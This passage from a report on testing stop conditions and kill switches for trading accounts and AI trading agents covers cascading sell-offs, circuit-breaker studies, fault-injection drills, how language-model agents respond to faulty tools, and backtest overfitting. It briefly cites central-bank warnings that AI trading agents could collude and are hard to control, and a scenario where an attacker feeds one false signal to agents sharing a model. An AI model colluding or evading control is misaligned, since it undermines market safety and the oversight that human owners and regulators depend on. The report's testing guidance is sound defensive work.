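With halving, the total loss never exceeds about 27%, however many times the account restarts. A tighter cap would normally trip too often, because at 3.75% a healthy account at full size would last only about 16 trading days on average. Halving the positions along with the cap keeps the cap the same size relative to the account's volatility, so false trips are no more frequent than before. However, the account earns half as much after each trip, until the owner restores its size.

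Short pauses can let losses build up much faster. NeuraTrade's pause lasts an hour after three losing trades. If an agent trades around the clock and loses 1% in ten minutes before each pause, it completes 20 cycles in a day and loses

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A separate 3% daily limit would end this during the fourth cycle. Without one, the owner can cap automatic restarts, for example by requiring a person's approval after the second trip in a day.

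### When many systems stop together

The calculations so far assume that one account's selling barely affects prices. If many systems sell all their positions at once, they push prices down, which can trip other systems' stops.

Borrowing makes this worse. Suppose a fund has 20 million dollars of its own, holds 100 million in shares, and may hold at most five times its own money. If the shares fall 5%, they are worth 95 million and the fund has 15 million of its own left. It can then hold only 75 million in shares, so it has to sell 20 million. In the simulated market of *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (2009), funds below such a limit steady prices by buying when they fall. Funds that reach the limit have to sell as prices fall, and the largest price drops all happened when leverage was at its maximum.

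In the simplest version of Kohli's model, an initial fall grows to

final fall = initial fall / (1 − κ)

where κ is the further fall that automatic selling causes for each 1% that prices drop. With κ at 0.5, a 2% fall becomes 4%, and with κ at 0.8 it becomes 10%. At 1 or more, the fall would feed itself without limit. Kohli's full simulation is less explosive, because each extra dollar of selling moves the price by less than the one before.

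That simulation uses the daily returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022 and adds AI-managed portfolios with automatic risk rules. When those portfolios held 5% of the market, their trading pushed the index down by 1.4% or more in the worst 1% of five-day periods. At 15%, the figure was 2.2%. Kohli also replayed past crises with the portfolios holding 10% of the market. The portfolios deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points but made the bottom of the 2008 crisis slightly shallower, because they sold early and had started buying again before prices bottomed out.

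When every portfolio used a drawdown rule, spreading each sale over five days reduced the extreme falls by 34%. Giving the portfolios different thresholds reduced them by only 8%, which could be chance. For rules that sell when volatility rises, varied settings cut the falls by 65% and slower selling by 19%. An owner can therefore reduce the damage from a drawdown cap by closing positions in stages, unless the stop is responding to a fast runaway.

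Kohli found that using more varied AI models did not reduce market-wide selling. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends such variety to address a different danger, in which an attacker sends one false signal to every agent that shares a model. Kohli's results support variety in that case. A false signal to a model used by 80% of the agents caused a fall of 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the agents were split equally among ten models and the signal reached only one model.

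Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, but language models may behave differently. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes a European Central Bank simulation of investors deciding whether to leave a fund. Simple agents that learned by trial and error tended to stay or leave together, sometimes without good reason. Language models formed different expectations of one another, so only some left, and how many would leave was hard to predict. A shared drawdown cap could still make them sell together, because it triggers regardless of what each model concludes.

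Robinhood's agentic accounts hold 250 million dollars so far, which is far below 1% of the US market, the lowest share Kohli simulated. But agents' share of trading may grow quickly at some brokers. The US head of Moomoo estimates that agents could account for about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*.

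### Do exchange-wide halts help?

An exchange-wide halt stops everyone's selling at once. The classic argument for a halt, as given in *Critical Market Crashes*, is that brokers gain time to contact clients and collect new instructions or money. But a halt also prevents traders from closing positions or completing hedges, which gives them a reason to sell before it begins. Their selling can bring the halt closer, which researchers call the magnet effect.

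*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a halt. In the market with a halt, volatility and trading rise sharply as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supports these predictions. This "magnet effect" alone isn't enough to decide whether to have halts, because the paper also finds that they can leave investors better or worse off overall.

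*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that China's market-wide halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at stocks that hit their own daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings on prices was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the threshold for a halt. This result is based on a small group of stocks.

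Other studies are more favourable to stops. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that limits on individual stocks calmed trading, but describes earlier evidence as controversial. In the simulated market of *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), which included traders with stop-loss rules, both price limits and halts contained a fall caused by mistaken orders. Halts worked better because, under a price limit, unfilled sell orders piled up and blocked the recovery. According to the study, this result may not apply to falls with other causes or to halts triggered by a whole index.

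These findings are compatible if the effect of a pause depends on why prices fell. A pause gives people time to find an error like Citigroup's, but it mostly postpones a fall caused by bad news. A different trigger may also weaken the magnet effect. In the theory of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility does less harm than one triggered by a price level.

A private stop doesn't cause such a rush as long as other traders don't know its threshold. Popular defaults weaken that protection, because if thousands of accounts bought the same shares at similar prices and all use a 15% cap, others can guess where they will sell.

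### Market-wide guardrails for AI trading

On 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of a halt aimed at AI. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), her speech at the European Central Bank's Sintra forum, she notes that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. That could change quickly, and agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could amplify volatility.

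The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which agent designs lead to herding. Breeden suggests that this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails that would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown", but she does not propose a new rule. She also asks whether markets that use agents are resilient enough and whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives.

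In September the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*), though an AI kill switch need not be a trading halt. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 says recent incidents had shown that both single agents and groups of agents are hard to control.

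The committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wants safeguards to grow with agents' authority. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of firms that answered in full used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. Professional traders also expect slow change, and St. Clair (2026) cites the risk of rogue agents as one reason in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*.

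To halt only AI trading, an exchange would need a way to tell which orders came from agents. Business Quarter reports that firms themselves will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. The halt would also have to let agents cancel orders and reduce positions. Otherwise, it could leave them with the half-completed hedges and unwanted holdings that a private stop is meant to close.

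## Testing the stops

A stop condition may run for years before a fault occurs, so errors in it can stay hidden until the owner needs it. Tests have to check whether the rule computes correctly, whether a trip stops the system, and whether the thresholds are well chosen. Passing one of these checks is little evidence that it will pass the others. For example, Knight Capital's position monitor showed a large position building up but had no way to stop the orders.

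### Boundary tests

A boundary test gives a rule an input near the point where its answer should change and compares the result with one worked out by hand. Ordinary days rarely expose mistakes in these rules, because their values are far from any threshold. The example account, starting the day at 100,000 dollars, might need these tests:

| Case | Input | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss exactly at the limit | Value falls to $97,000 | Daily limit trips |
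| Loss just inside the limit | Value falls to $97,000.01 | No trip |
| Day change | 2.9% lost just before the reset and 2.9% just after | Only a rolling 24-hour limit trips |
| Deposit during a loss | Account loses $4,000 and the owner adds $5,000 | Daily limit trips, high-water mark ignores the deposit |
| Missing price | One holding has no price | Trading pauses |
| Restart in mid-streak | Four losing days, a restart, a fifth losing day | Losing-day counter trips |
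| Flat day in mid-streak | Four losing days, a day at exactly 0%, another losing day | Depends on the owner's definition |
| Two agents spending at once | $9.20 of a $10 budget spent, two calls that could cost $0.50 each | Only one call goes out |

The flat day has no correct answer until the owner decides whether it resets the count. Writing the test forces that decision.

Rounding can also affect whether a stop trips when a loss is exactly at the limit. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so a program that calculates a fall from $100,000 to $90,000 as 1 − 0.9 gets 0.09999999999999998. A cap written as "halt at 0.1 or more" then doesn't trip. Comparing amounts in whole cents avoids the problem.

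Daily resets need tests on both sides of a daylight saving change. Topstep's trading day begins at 5 p.m. US Central time, which is 22:00 UTC in summer and 23:00 UTC in winter. A program that always resets at 22:00 UTC would clear the day's recorded loss an hour early all winter.

A test of two agents spending at once can pass by luck, because one agent usually finishes before the other starts. The test should pause one agent just after it reads the total, then let the other try to spend. The budget must also be small enough that the two calls together exceed it. Some of Khan's budget tests did not meet this condition.

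A rule that never trips passes every test in which it shouldn't trip. In the study of lost replies described earlier, Wang therefore tried the violation detectors on known violations and known clean cases before trusting a count of zero violations. An owner can similarly check the tests by deliberately breaking a rule, for example by changing "at or above" to "above" in the code, which should make at least one test fail.

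### Drills and fault scripts

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system responds. In a drill, the owner trips a stop on a simulated or live system and measures the time from the trip to the last outgoing action. If a program sends twenty $500 orders a second and the last one reaches the broker three seconds after the trip, the program has sent another $30,000 of orders. The time should come from the broker's log, because the program's own log leaves out anything sent by a second copy of the program.

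These scripts cover faults from the earlier sections:

| System | Fault to inject | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | The program resends an order every second and loses about $17 each time | Orders stop within five seconds of a $3,000 loss, and a restart doesn't resume them |
| Trading | The reported balance freezes while the account loses money and the monitor's heartbeats continue | Trading pauses within 45 seconds |
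| Trading | The stop trips with a $30,000 sale waiting, and the sale fills before the cancellation arrives | The account sells the shares only once |
| AI agent | A service pays a $200 invoice but its reply gets lost, and the agent then crashes and restarts | The service records exactly one payment |
| AI agent | Every call to one tool fails | The agent makes no more than five calls to it |
| AI agent | A price tool returns a value 40% too low in the usual format | No order goes out until a second source confirms the price |

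The 45 seconds allow for a balance up to 30 seconds old, a check every 10 seconds and 5 seconds to act.

The script also has to confirm that the fault took place. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected faults into the software around an agent, but 500 trials on each of two computers produced no proof that the service's reply had been lost or delayed. Xu counted those results as unknown and ran a new experiment that logged each injected fault. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested the injector before collecting data, checking that it did not affect clean runs and that it fired each fault exactly once. Even so, two of the four faults fired in fewer than three quarters of their trials, because they fired only when the agent called a particular tool. Kraishan left out the trials in which the fault never fired.

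Testing with a simulated broker won't show that the monitor has the wrong password for the real one. To test the live connection, the owner can hold a very small position and temporarily lower the daily limit to a few dollars. A person should then confirm that the normal limit has been restored and that nothing else is left over from the test. Leftover test data caused Knight's trading loss in October 2011.

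Frequent drills shorten the time that a broken stop goes unnoticed. With the failure rate assumed earlier, the chance that a layer is broken when a fault arrives falls from 5% with yearly drills to 0.4% with monthly drills. Proving that a stop is reliable takes many more drills, because after 30 successes in a row the true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

### What agents do when their tools fail

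Kraishan's results show why a stop should not depend on the agent noticing a fault. Six models attempted 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares, in 1,920 trials. When a tool returned an explicit error, the models treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked normally. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the one model family on which Kraishan tested it.

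The same data can help judge three simple stops. Kraishan ended every trial after 15 tool calls. Clean runs reached that limit 23.2% of the time and runs with a fault between 24.8% and 31.7%, depending on the fault, so reaching a limit this tight would be almost no evidence that a tool had failed. A rule that trips after three identical calls in a row would catch only 0.8% to 1.8% of faulty runs. One that trips after any three consecutive calls to the same tool, identical or not, would catch 12.5% to 22.2%. Kraishan gives no matching figure for clean runs, which an owner would need before using that rule.

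Even without faults, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with this normal variation, only one of the four faults, the loss of a tool, clearly did serious damage, reducing the share of matching results to 39.9%. All four would seem to do serious damage if compared with a single clean run.

Larger models are not necessarily safer. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) compared two open models, one six times the size of the other, in three kinds of agent software. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model lost at least as large a share of its normal score as the smaller one. The models in both studies are small or old by current standards, so owners should repeat such tests on the model they will run.

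A fault script should also state the right response. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) labels each fault by whether a retry can succeed. A retry can succeed after a brief timeout, but not after the provider has suspended the account. To test how an agent responds, *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records its session with real tools, then replays the session with one tool response altered, first without a proposed fix and then with it. For the weakest agent tested, adding retries raised success after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. When the tool returned stale data, no fix raised success above about 40%. Once the agent departs from the recorded session, its later calls go to the live tools, so an owner should connect those tools to test accounts.

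Xu studied what happens to half-finished actions by replaying 96 recorded model responses through different versions of an agent's software. A separate log at the receiving service recorded what happened. The ten types of fault included crashes, repeated requests and hard stops. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each of the three simpler versions duplicated an action 117 times, while the full version duplicated none. The full version saved every action before sending it, gave it a fixed identifier and, after a crash, checked with the service whether the action had taken place. Without that check, the software still avoided duplicates, but in all 100 crash trials it could not determine whether the action had taken place.

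These protections made the full version about seven times slower than the simplest one. A check that only refused unauthorised actions blocked all 100 without reducing speed. The trials reused 24 test cases, so the evidence is less varied than the number of trials suggests.

### A simulation protocol for thresholds

Drills show whether a 15% drawdown cap works, but not whether 15% is a sensible figure. That requires many histories in which the owner knows when, or whether, a fault began:

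1. Generate healthy histories. For a trading account, they should include extreme days, turbulent periods and an uncertain Sharpe ratio, as Landolfi's simulations did.
2. Copy each history and add one fault at a random date, varying its type and size.
3. Run every layer alone, then all of them together, then all but one.
4. Record the false trips per year, the detection delay, the loss at the trip and the layer that tripped first.

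The date should be random because the time a failing account takes to trip the 15% cap depends on how far down it already is. It takes about 130 trading days if the account starts at its high, but about 83 if it is already 8% down.

For simple cases, formulas can check the simulation. When the example account's Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to −1, each layer alone should give roughly these results:

| Layer | False trips a year | Average detection delay | Average loss after the fault begins |
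|---|---|---|---|
| 3% daily limit, checked at the close | 0.30 | 560 days | 35% |
| Five losing days | 3.3 | 51 days | 3% |
| 15% drawdown cap | about 0.5 | 130 days | 8% |
| 60-day floor at −0.14% | about 1 | about 100 days | about 6% |

The last column is the delay multiplied by the failing account's average daily loss of 0.063%. The drawdown cap's figure is below 15% because the account may still reach new highs after the fault begins. The losing-day counter has the shortest delay and the smallest loss only because it trips so often on any account.

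The layers also stop healthy accounts, so some trips after a fault would have happened anyway. Running the layers on each history with and without the fault shows which trips the fault caused.

Rare trips require long simulations. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so measuring a false-trip rate to within 10% takes about 100 trips. That takes about 330 simulated years for the daily limit and 1,000 for a rule that trips falsely once a decade. A computer can easily generate 10,000 histories of three years each.

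### Removing one layer at a time

Babu and Agrawal used this method to study software that repairs an agent's failures. They compared the full system with five versions, each with one component removed or relaxed, on the same 100 tasks with the same controlled faults, for a total of 9,000 runs. A separate experiment gave every method the same number of recovery attempts, so that extra attempts could not explain a better result. With one recovery attempt, choosing a repair to fit the fault completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for plain retries.

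For the example account, removing the losing-day counter reduces false trips from at most 5.1 a year to at most 1.8. Removing the daily limit prevents only 0.3 false trips a year and lets a runaway program keep running until the drawdown cap trips.

Layers that back each other up can seem unnecessary in such a test. In the irregular loss from an earlier section, the account loses 0.3% a day for four days and gains 0.2% on the fifth. If the account was earning its healthy average beforehand, the performance floor trips on day 46, after a loss of about 9%. Removing the drawdown cap doesn't change this. Removing the floor delays the stop until day 81, when the cap trips at 15%. With both removed, the account never stops, because this pattern trips neither the daily limit nor the losing-day counter. An owner should therefore also remove layers in pairs, and keep simulating after the first trip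 to see which other layers would have tripped later.

### Why a backtest alone misleads

A backtest runs a rule on past prices. It is useful for checking that a simulation resembles the real market, but ten years of healthy returns trip the example account's daily limit only about three times and its drawdown cap about five times, and may contain no real faults.

Backtests also make it easy to choose a threshold that did well only by chance. Suppose an owner tests 20 stop settings on ten years of the healthy account's returns, and each keeps the account out of the market 10% of the time. Each setting actually lowers returns by about 1.6 percentage points a year. Chance moves the measured effect by about the same amount, so each setting has a 16% chance of appearing to help. If the results were independent, at least one setting would appear to help 97% of the time, and on average the best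 would appear to add about 1.4 points a year. Similar thresholds stop on many of the same days, so the real bias is smaller.

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) lists the stop-loss among five settings a researcher can adjust in even a very simple strategy. Across thousands of securities, the possible combinations run into the billions. The usual safeguard is to choose the settings on one part of the record and test them on the rest. Bailey and colleagues object that this ignores how many settings the researcher tried, and that researchers already know what happened in the reserved period. They also cite advice not to use the method with fewer than 1,000 observations, which would take about 2,000 years to collect if each trip of the drawdown cap counts as one observation.

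Their alternative estimates the chance that the best setting on one set of data ranks below the median on another. The researcher divides the record into an even number of blocks, picks the best setting on half of them, and ranks it on the other half. This is repeated for every possible division (252 for ten blocks), and the estimate is the share of divisions in which the chosen setting falls below the median. If that share is half, choosing the best setting was no better than picking one at random.

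Carr and López de Prado (2013), in *Determining Optimal Trading Rules Without Backtesting*, avoid searching the historical record altogether. They use it only to estimate how prices move, in a model where the price is pulled towards a target:

next price = (1 − φ) × target + φ × current price + σ × z

Here z is a standard normal random draw, σ sets the size of the random moves, and φ sets how slowly the price returns to its target. The simulation then generates 100,000 price paths and applies 441 combinations of stop-loss and profit-taking levels to each. A position that reaches neither level closes after 100 steps.

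When the target equalled the entry price and half of any gap between price and target closed within five steps, the best rules took small profits and allowed losses several times larger. As φ approached 1, prices came close to a random walk and no combination stood out. A backtest on such prices would still rank one combination first, but only by luck. For an account with independent returns, like the example account, the threshold should therefore be based on how much the owner can afford to lose and how many false trips they can tolerate.

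The simulation depends on the price model, which Bailey and colleagues warn can itself be overfitted or leave out important features. It also covers only exits from a single position in a working market, so the owner still has to add the software faults to the test.

Neither method corrects for unrealistic sale prices. A backtest usually assumes that the account can sell everything near the recorded price, but a large sale lowers the market price, as probably happened with Lobstar Wilde's tokens. A simulation should apply a higher trading cost to large or hurried sales, especially when the stop trips in a falling market.

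### Testing duties under EU rules

RTS 6, the European Commission's regulation for firms that trade by algorithm, requires these firms to review their trading systems, strategies and controls every year. The firm's risk management function writes a validation report, its internal audit function (if it has one) checks the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. It must also test its systems and controls with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, without affecting live trading.

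A runaway program can far exceed a test load based on its busiest minute. A firm whose busiest minute had 20 orders might test 40 orders a minute, but Citigroup's faulty router generated about 36,000 a minute in 2021. The stop should also pass a test at the program's maximum sending rate.

In its 2026 briefing, ESMA asks firms to assess themselves against RTS 6 article by article. It recommends that firms consider a new test whenever they change a threshold, the kill switch or an alert, replace a data feed, or retrain a model. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that the EU-wide review behind the briefing found most firms had built pre-trade checks into their risk management, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

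The UK's FCA reported in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its review of ten firms, that self-assessments had improved since 2018, though some left out parts of RTS 6 entirely. The better firms added new market shocks to their simulations as they occurred, and introduced algorithms with small, closely watched live trades. Others tested too few scenarios or had no written testing procedures. The FCA required attestations, which are formal commitments to improve, from two firms.

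The Dutch regulator AFM announced in April 2026 that it would request validation reports from a number of firms and banks in the third quarter (*Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified*). It expects firms to understand the specific risks of AI and to be able to explain and audit their algorithms.

The FCA also found that firms using another company's algorithms relied on that company's simulation tests. Retail customers who use an agent built into a broker's app are in a similar position. They can test the limits and off switch the broker provides, but not the software behind those controls.
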